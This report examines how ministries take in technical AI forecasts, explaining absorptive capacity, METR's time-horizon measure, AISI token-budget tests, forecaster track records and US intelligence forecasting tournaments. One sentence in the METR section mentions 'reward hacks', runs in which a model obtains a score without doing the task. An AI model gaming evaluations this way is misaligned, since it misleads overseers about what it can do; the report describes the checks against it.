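# How governments take in and use technical forecasts of AI capabilities

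## What it means for a government to absorb a technical forecast

A technical forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a dated statement, preferably with a probability attached, of what AI systems will be able to do. Governments receive such forecasts from research groups, companies and their own scientists, along with test results for existing systems and descriptions of possible futures. This material bears on decisions that ministries and legislatures already face, such as how to protect hospitals from automated hacking, which AI products to buy, and whether to regulate the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time). To use it, a government needs people who can understand it and a procedure for getting it to decision-makers before they decide, and many governments are short of both.

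Researchers who study organisations use the term "absorptive capacity" for an organisation's ability to recognise outside knowledge, understand it, adapt it to its own tasks and act on it. The idea began as a theory about business firms and needs some adjustment to apply to a ministry.

### Absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. Its central claim is that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know about the field and related ones. Cohen and Levinthal based this claim on the psychology of learning. Memory works by association, so people remember a new fact more easily when they can connect it to something they already know. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language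 Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP. An organisation's prior knowledge therefore limits both what it can learn and what it can recognise as worth learning. A ministry where nobody has run a machine-learning experiment will have trouble distinguishing an important test result from publicity.

The handicap also grows with time. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field misses the signals that would have changed its mind, so it sees no reason to start again. If it does start again, catching up costs more because it has less to build on. Cohen and Levinthal call this condition "lockout", and note the irony that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to value more of it properly.

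Hiring can only partly solve the problem, on their account, because much of the knowledge that makes outside expertise usable is about the organisation itself (its routines, its needs, who knows what), and newcomers learn it slowly. Appointing one gifted go-between is not enough either. Firms do rely on "gatekeepers", who watch the outside world and restate technical information in a form their colleagues can follow. The equivalent in government is a translator, a person or unit that restates technical findings in the terms of a decision, and policy questions in testable terms. But colleagues also need some background to understand the restated version. When a field changes quickly and nobody can say in advance which department a finding will matter to, an organisation does better to expose a broad range of its people to the outside than to rely on a single central gatekeeper.

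All of this rests on psychology and studies of industrial research, so applying it to the state is an analogy. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of countries' capacity to learn about AI, argues that the analogy is strained because public purposes are contested, public institutions have porous boundaries, and institutional delay can protect legitimate interests. A firm loses money when it sits on good information, but a parliament that holds hearings before acting on the same information may be doing its job. Within management research, *A thematic analysis and critical assessment of absorptive capacity* (2002) found that "absorptive capacity" was becoming a catch-all for anything to do with knowledge in a firm, with little work on the underlying processes.

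One remedy is to break the concept into stages that an observer can check one at a time. Zahra and George (2002), in a review also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, separated potential capacity, which covers acquiring and assimilating knowledge, from realised capacity, which covers transforming and exploiting it. The distinction matters because an organisation can be good at acquiring and assimilating knowledge but bad at transforming and exploiting it, and so spend resources on knowledge that brings little benefit. For public bodies, these stages can be restated as four steps.

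| Step | What happens in a ministry | How it commonly breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | The result reaches someone on the staff | Nobody follows the source, or the result is confidential |
| Understand | Staff work out what it shows, under which conditions and how surely | Readers take the headline number and drop the conditions |
| Translate | Someone connects it to a decision the ministry faces | The summary is accurate and answers no question anyone has |
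| Act | A person with authority decides in the light of it, which may mean deciding to change nothing | The paper arrives after the decision, or nobody owns the decision |

There is little evidence on where real ministries fail, but two studies examine steps close to these. In *Institutional capacity to acquire, assess, adapt and apply evidence in Brazil*, De Lima, Angulo-Tuesta and colleagues (2026) questioned officials in the science and technology secretariat of Brazil's health ministry. Agreement that the secretariat had the capacity was 82% for acquiring evidence, 72% for assessing it, 47% for adapting it and 63% for applying it. Only a third agreed that it had staff qualified to present evidence concisely and accessibly, while 58% agreed that it had outside contractors to do this. The percentages are rough because there were only twelve respondents, all describing their own workplace.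 Two-thirds of them held doctorates, which makes it harder to blame the low score for adapting evidence on a lack of education.

Norwegian data suggest the same. Thune, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ministries' use of research in policymaking*, applied the distinction between potential and realised capacity to 14 ministries. Of the officials surveyed, 6% had a doctorate and 70% a master's degree. Some routines varied markedly between ministries. Thune and colleagues counted as routines time to read, access to databases, a research unit, and staff employed to link research and policy. They described the health ministry as having highly educated staff, a small research budget of its own and well-developed routines, a pattern they associate with high use of research. The survey's response rate was 28%, and they warn of response bias, so the reported levels of use are probably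 too high. This bias affects the comparison between ministries less.

### Evaluation, forecast and scenario

Much goes wrong at the second step because officials treat three different products as one. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether AI systems could break into a hospital's computer network without expert help, and one official there receives three documents on the question.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under stated conditions. A result might read, "In March, testers gave the model 20 simulated hospital networks, standard hacking tools, ten hours and $500 of computing per attempt. It took control of seven of the networks."

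A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 a publicly available model will be able to take control of at least 15 of 20 specified networks under specified conditions."

A scenario is a possible future that planners use to test their plans, usually without assigning it a probability. For example, a scenario might read, "It is 2029. AI agents break into badly maintained networks within hours of a software flaw becoming public, and two regional hospitals have gone back to paper records. Who decides which wards close?"

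The evaluation, the forecast and the scenario can each mislead in a different way. The evaluation describes one model under one set of conditions. The model might have scored higher with more computing power, or lower in a real hospital with alert staff. The forecast can be checked once the date has passed, but a single miss is weak evidence against a 60% estimate, and judging a forecaster requires many such forecasts. The scenario can't be checked this way. It is useful if it leads the ministry to discover that its emergency plan assumes a working network, but it doesn't help the ministry decide how much money the danger deserves compared with others.

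In practice, people quickly move from a measurement to a forecast. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. In early 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, used that measure to forecast a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work. The inference may be reasonable, but the forecast is the blogger's, and an official who files it under "METR results" has mislabelled it. METR also produces forecasts of its own, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists both an update to the time-horizon measurements and a researcher's model of when AI will automate nearly all AI research. The month before, Thomas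 Kwa of METR had published a note answering misinterpretations of the measure.

### What counts as use

A ministry may receive, understand and translate a forecast without any visible change. Whether that counts as failure depends on what "use" means. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, drew on years of work with the US government to set out seven meanings, most of which fall into three broad kinds.

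In instrumental use, which is what most people have in mind, a finding changes a specific decision. The health ministry reads the evaluation and orders hospitals to separate their patient records from the public internet. In conceptual use, a finding changes how officials see a problem without leading directly to a particular decision. After reading the forecast, the ministry's security staff stop thinking of break-ins as the work of a few skilled criminals, and two years later that shift influences a budget request that does not mention the forecast. Symbolic use means citing or commissioning research for reasons that have little to do with its content. The ministry quotes the evaluation to defend a supplier it had already chosen, or commissions a new study so that it can say the matter is under review.

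Conceptual use is probably the most common in government and the hardest to see. Weiss argued in a 1977 article that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. This makes forecasting units and advisory offices hard to evaluate. An evaluation that counts only the decisions a named forecast changed will miss most of their influence. Citations in ministers' speeches are also a poor measure, because counting them treats symbolic use as success.

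### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Absorption also depends on what the supplier provides, since some information is easier to absorb. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, and proposes three conditions that information has to meet before decision-makers use it. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the user faces, at the right time and scale. Farmers, for example, get much more help from a forecast of when rain will come than from one of the total amount. Information is credible if the user believes it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if the user thinks the process behind it was fair and took the relevant interests into account.

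An assessment must reach a minimum on each of the three conditions, and strength on two does not make up for failure on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific exercise, but its intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care over credibility but ran into a problem of legitimacy when participants from developing countries asked why so few of their scientists were involved. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Involving officials in choosing the questions makes the answers more relevant but can make the science look political. Excluding them avoids that problem but may lead to findings that are of no use to them.

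Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, added that effective systems address this by setting up institutions for communication, translation and mediation between the two sides. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists warn the public about eruptions, the argument draws on more than 30 cases. That is a broad base, but the cases concern the environment and development. Cash and colleagues also say that thresholds exist without saying where they lie. Wherever the framework is used, this makes it easy to find the missing condition after a failure but hard to predict a failure, so the framework works better as a list of things to check.

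They observe that few decision-makers can judge technical work themselves, so they go by who took part, which organisation stands behind the result, and whether its earlier results held up. A ministry with low absorptive capacity therefore depends on reputations. This matters especially for AI, a young field where reputations rest on short track records.

### Why AI strains the process

A ministry can take two years to absorb a study of school class sizes and lose little, but AI results become outdated much sooner. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At that pace, a paper that takes twelve months to commission, review and clear will give time horizons about ten times too low when it appears. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but in November 2026 *AI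 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the improvement as rapid and added that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The tests become outdated too. METR reported in February 2026 that most of the tasks behind its original measurement had taken human contractors eight hours or less, and that it had to build longer ones to keep up.

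Another difficulty is that AI developers know the most about their own systems, and outsiders who want to measure the newest ones need the developers' permission. In the autumn of 2026, METR had a high level of access when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, METR could disclose that there were redactions, and METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publication might speed up the race that worries governments. But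 an official who reads the report learns its conclusion without being able to check it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason for an independent reader to want to see it.

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this situation an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers may have to decide before there is clear evidence on capabilities and risks. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) adds that public institutions can err by dismissing harms because the data are incomplete or by claiming more certainty than the data allow. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's website, suggests that reliable evaluation could make decisions faster and more confident. That follows only if the later steps also work. In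 the Brazilian secretariat, people who had little trouble finding or judging evidence were weakest at translation.

### The bodies that do the absorbing

Governments have built several kinds of body to do some or all of this work. Intelligence agencies have run forecasting tournaments, in which participants assign probabilities to questions with set end dates and the organisers score the answers. Technology assessment offices study a technology's likely effects and the policy options for a legislature. The Office of Technology Assessment did this for the US Congress until 1995, and units serving the German and British parliaments still do. Science advice offices, such as the UK Government Office for Science, work inside the executive and bring research to ministers and departments. AI safety institutes test advanced AI systems and inform government, usually without regulatory powers. The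 British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. International expert panels review the evidence for many governments at once, and the largest example in AI is the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to it, while the more than 100 experts who contributed to the report kept full discretion over its content.

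## Reading METR's time horizons: what an official has to know

Many of the documents that reach these bodies rely on one measurement, METR's time horizon. Fox describes it as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report* in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers. The British government's AI 2030 scenarios also quote it. In the latest update, in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that publicly available models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

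The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who take METR's chart as evidence that artificial general intelligence is close, worriers who take it as a sign of coming catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart covers programming and AI research tasks, and doesn't measure job losses or the odds of an AI takeover.

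### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) describes the method that METR still largely follows. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a trading program by rewriting it for a graphics chip takes eight. A computer program scores every attempt.

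Skilled people then did the tasks against the clock. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and the paper drew on more than 800 of their attempts, 2,529 hours of work in all. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. (A geometric mean is an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one.)

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, the AI runs. METR connects a model to a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and keeps it working through many steps. Staff adjust this set-up on a small practice set of tasks, then run the model six separate times on each task in the main set, roughly 1,000 runs in all. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers then look for "reward hacks", runs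 in which the model got the score without doing the task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

For each model, METR now has a set of task lengths and success rates. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to them, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success whatever the value of b. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025. Across models released since 2019, it had doubled about every seven months.

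A time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people. People often misread it as the length of time an AI system can work unattended. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### What the number leaves out

Whether a 50% success rate is enough depends on the use. A criminal who attacks a hundred hospitals needs only a few successes, while an agency that pays benefits needs to get nearly every case right. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of between five and six hours. On a curve with that slope, the 90% horizon would be about 13 times shorter than the 50% one, or around two hours. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks,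 all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 50% in a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would have helped only with those.

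The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. In one of its *Notes*, from March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

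*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmark and workplace is much larger. Naam compared estimated horizons for recent models with figures that OpenAI and Google published from their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The estimates were converted from models' scores on a general capability index, not measured by METR, and the conversion may account for part of the gap. But the direction agrees with METR's own findings on messy work. A constant 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam believes the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

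METR's task times come from people who know the field but not the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a few changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. By that ratio, a 27-hour task might take an insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. A ministry that wants to know whether AI could do the work of its own experienced staff should use the insider's time.

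Finally, officials can learn little from the measurement about fields other than software. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. For the health ministry in the earlier example, a 27-hour horizon has some bearing on hacking and very little on whether AI can run a hospital ward's admissions.

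### Why the measurement is getting harder

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The shortage made estimates of models' horizons imprecise. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

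The November figures come from new, harder tasks with answers that testers can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. METR also added more open-ended work, which is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

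Longer tasks cost more to time, since one person's attempt at a 27-hour task takes most of a working week. Tasks that depend on judgement need expert graders, who are slow and may disagree. Tasks that are easy to score also tend to favour AI. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Automatic tests therefore tend to cover the skills that developers find easiest to train.

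*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis posted on LessWrong, tests how much METR's result depends on its treatment of the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version tested. The horizons were much less stable, and an error the size of the usual difference in speed between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler names one bias that could change the rate but had no data to test it. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

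Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes but elsewhere rose roughly as METR assumes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This weakens conclusions from the early part of METR's chart more than those from horizons of several hours.

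### From a briefing to a law

Suppose an official wrote a briefing in March 2025 using a time horizon of one hour and a doubling time of seven months. The projected horizon is the starting horizon multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the months ahead divided by the doubling time. This gives about seven hours for November 2026, 20 months later, but METR then measured up to 27 hours.

The projection was too low by a factor of nearly four. A doubling time of about 4.2 months would have produced the right answer, though the comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks in between. The abstract of the March 2025 paper says that the trend may have accelerated in 2024, and a briefing that gave only the seven-month figure would have left out this warning. Press reports can also contain errors, such as Newsroom America's statement that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four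 months, when the figure was seven.

Now suppose that parliament passes a law that takes effect 18 months after November 2026, in May 2028.

| Starting figure | Doubling time | Months ahead | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months | 20 | about 7 hours (METR measured up to 27) |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 18 | about 160 hours |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 18 | about 860 hours |

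Kwa and colleagues count 167 hours as a month of work, so the two projections for 2028 are roughly one month and five months of a skilled contractor's time. Both assume that the trend continues, and the longer projection, 860 hours, is far beyond the horizons METR has measured.

Suppose the law requires a person to approve any software an AI agent writes for a hospital before the hospital uses it. At a time horizon of 160 hours, the reviewer would have to check up to a month of a contractor's work at a time, which is a large but manageable job. At 860 hours, a single delivery could contain five months of work, and one approval at the end would provide little protection. The law would need to require checks while the agent was still working.

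If the law instead imposed extra safety tests on models with a horizon above one working month, the leading models would reach the threshold just as the law took effect under the slower projection. Under the faster projection, they would cross it around September 2027, and models eight months behind them would cross it by May 2028. The tests would then apply to many more companies than the drafters had in mind. Even the slower projection has models reaching a one-month horizon earlier than Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025, when they estimated it would happen between late 2028 and early 2031.

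The drafters don't have to decide which rate is right if they include a review clause for summer 2027. By that June, the slower rate would give a time horizon of about 54 hours and the faster one about 104. The ministry could then revise the threshold before the law took effect, provided METR was still using comparable tasks. An error in the 27-hour figure would do less harm than an error in the doubling time. If the figure were off by a factor of 2.3, the predicted date of reaching any threshold would move by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower.

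### The testing budget

A horizon also depends on how much computing the testers allow. In July 2026 AISI, the British institute, published *More compute, more capability*, a briefing on tests in which staff ran the same models with token limits from low to very high, instead of scoring each model once at a fixed limit.

On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task lifted the 80% time horizon of the leading models from about two hours to about 14. AISI also found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and testers may record a failure when the model only ran out of tokens. In one AISI exercise, no model with fewer than 30 million tokens finished a simulated attack that would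 take a human expert about 20 hours.

The token budget also changes how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of extra computing. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. AISI's earlier estimate for cyber tasks, a doubling every 4.7 months, used the 2.5-million-token limit.

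Testers can't solve the problem by always raising the token budget. In earlier work on cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more tokens. The effect also varies by subject. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI says extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

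A health ministry should treat a hacking score from a test with a small token budget as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and worry less about the budget behind a medical-advice score. Hacking tests should use as many tokens as an attacker would pay for, and AISI points out that this number grows as the price of tokens falls. METR checks whether models had enough tokens, but an official should still ask what the token limit was on METR's longest tasks.

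### How forecasts of AI have fared

Officials often want forecasts from better qualified people, but the recent record of such forecasts is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

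Some of the misses were large. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

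Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between that trend and the older one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rose from 2% to 4% should later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%.

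These results come from one forecaster's selection of questions, and the questions are related. Faster progress than expected would make forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue all wrong, so many misses may reflect a single surprise. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the median for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was 20 points too low.

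It can be hard to tell whether a forecast was right. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the leading 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too conservative. In November METR's figure had risen to 27 hours, close to the original forecast, but the tasks had changed, and we don't know what the figure would have been on the old ones.

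The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round. Despite its title, it measured a change in how important respondents expect AI to be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

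LEAP also asked about dates, but the post gives no earlier round to compare them with. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050. To count as AGI, a system must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperforms nine in ten colleagues. An official who quotes "experts expect AGI by 2050" without this definition will mislead colleagues who have a weaker one in mind.

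An official can check a forecast with simple arithmetic, as LEAP's question about METR's measurement shows. At the start of the survey, the leading 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027, about 17 months after the survey began. The experts' date implies a doubling time of about 20 months, so they were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown. They may have had good reasons, and a ministry should ask for them before it plans around 2030. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and 3.5 hours, but before the survey closed METR had already published a measurement of three hours and six minutes.

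### Questions to ask, and people who can ask them

A competent reader of any such number would want answers to these questions before it goes into a briefing:

- Is this a measurement, or has someone extended a measurement into the future? Who did that, and at what rate?
- What were the tasks, and how close are they to the work or the threat this ministry cares about?
- What success rate does the headline assume, and what does the decision require?
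- Did people actually do the longest tasks, and were they newcomers or insiders?
- How many tasks did the best model fail, and how wide is the confidence interval?
- How much computing did the testers allow, and were scores still rising when they stopped?
- Have the tasks or the method changed since the earlier figure in the comparison?
- Which models are missing? METR covers only some public models and warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable ones.
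- What would the ministry do differently if the figure were half as large, or four times as large?

Few officials could answer all of these questions alone. A statistician can answer those about intervals and curves without being an AI specialist. Those about computing budgets, scaffolds and reward hacks require someone who has run evaluations, because published summaries often leave these details out. Judging whether the tasks resemble the threat requires someone who knows how hospital networks work, and that person is probably already in the ministry. A translator has to bring these people together and put the last question to the minister's office.

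A ministry can build some of this skill cheaply. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so a statistician can rerun the calculation with different assumptions. ErnestScribbler did so with AI writing practically all the code, which suggests that programming skill is no longer the main obstacle. METR's staff also ran a two-hour exercise in which they pretended to have AI systems with horizons of about 200 hours, close to the slower projection for May 2028. A policy team could run the same exercise on its own work.

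## Forecasting tournaments in intelligence agencies

Intelligence analysts were making forecasts long before AI researchers were. Many of their reports to ministers and presidents estimate what another country will do next, usually in words such as "likely". From 2010 the US intelligence agencies also paid for numerical forecasts, which they could score once they knew the outcome. These forecasts were often accurate, but analysts almost never cited them.

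Two of the four steps, acquiring and understanding the forecasts, were fairly easy. The agencies had commissioned the forecasts, and a percentage chance that a government will fall is simpler to understand than a time horizon. The other two steps, translation and action, were harder.

### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. According to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, the programme sought better ways to get probabilities from many people, combine them mathematically and present the result. Five teams from universities and industry competed. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, typical questions were whether the euro would fall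 below $1.20 within a year and whether Tunisia's president would flee into exile within six months. Over four years, forecasters made more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions.

The standard measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. For N yes/no questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

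- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Some studies add up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes/no question, so an official should check which version a study uses before comparing scores.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. However, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, notes that averaging daily scores gives forecasters a reason to put their probabilities too high when a question can close early, as "Will this happen by December?" can.

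The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. It trained its volunteers to use base rates (how often similar events have happened before) and grouped them into teams. Each year it put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. Their accuracy held up in later years, which suggests skill more than luck.

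The project's most accurate method took each person's latest forecast, gave more weight to people with better records, and moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. This last step makes sense when forecasters know different things. If ten people each have separate evidence for an event and each says 70%, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, put the project's margin over the other four teams at 35% to 72%.

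### The market for insiders

The agencies also ran a prediction market in which their staff traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. If a contract that pays $1 for a North Korean nuclear test by December sells for 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 60%.

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) opened in 2010 on a classified network. Traders used points instead of money. Prediction markets were a sensitive subject because in 2003 the Pentagon had cancelled a planned market in geopolitical events a day after announcing it, amid objections to people betting on national security.

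*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) traces the market's later history. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people but needed a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020.

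One official estimated that analysts had cited the prediction market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. The agencies circulated Good Judgment's training material, but none of the 25 people whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put the tournament's forecasts into a finished report.

### Did outsiders beat analysts with secrets?

The tournament is best known for the claim that superforecasters, working from public information, beat intelligence analysts with classified access by 30%. David Ignatius of the Washington Post reported a version of this claim in November 2013, citing a participant in the project. The main evidence came later, from a study by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which found that Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the ICPM on 139 questions from late 2013 to early summer 2014.

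Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that the study's winning method pooled superforecasters with ordinary forecasters, and that nobody has data comparing superforecasters alone with the ICPM. The study also compared a poll with a market. According to technicalities and colleagues, Good Judgment's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they also traded in a market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% difference therefore probably came from the way Good Judgment combined the forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the best method after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it.

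The ICPM's traders were not necessarily experts on the questions they answered. They picked their own questions, and as a commenter on Arb's review pointed out, a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble as a break from work. The comparison supports the narrower claim, still uncomfortable for the agencies, that access to secrets gave their market no visible advantage over a market of outsiders on these questions.

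Researchers also disagree about whether the ICPM beat the agencies' ordinary reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, posed 99 forecasts from 41 reports to the market as questions. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, five experienced analysts from outside the market estimated the probability each forecast implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than these estimates.

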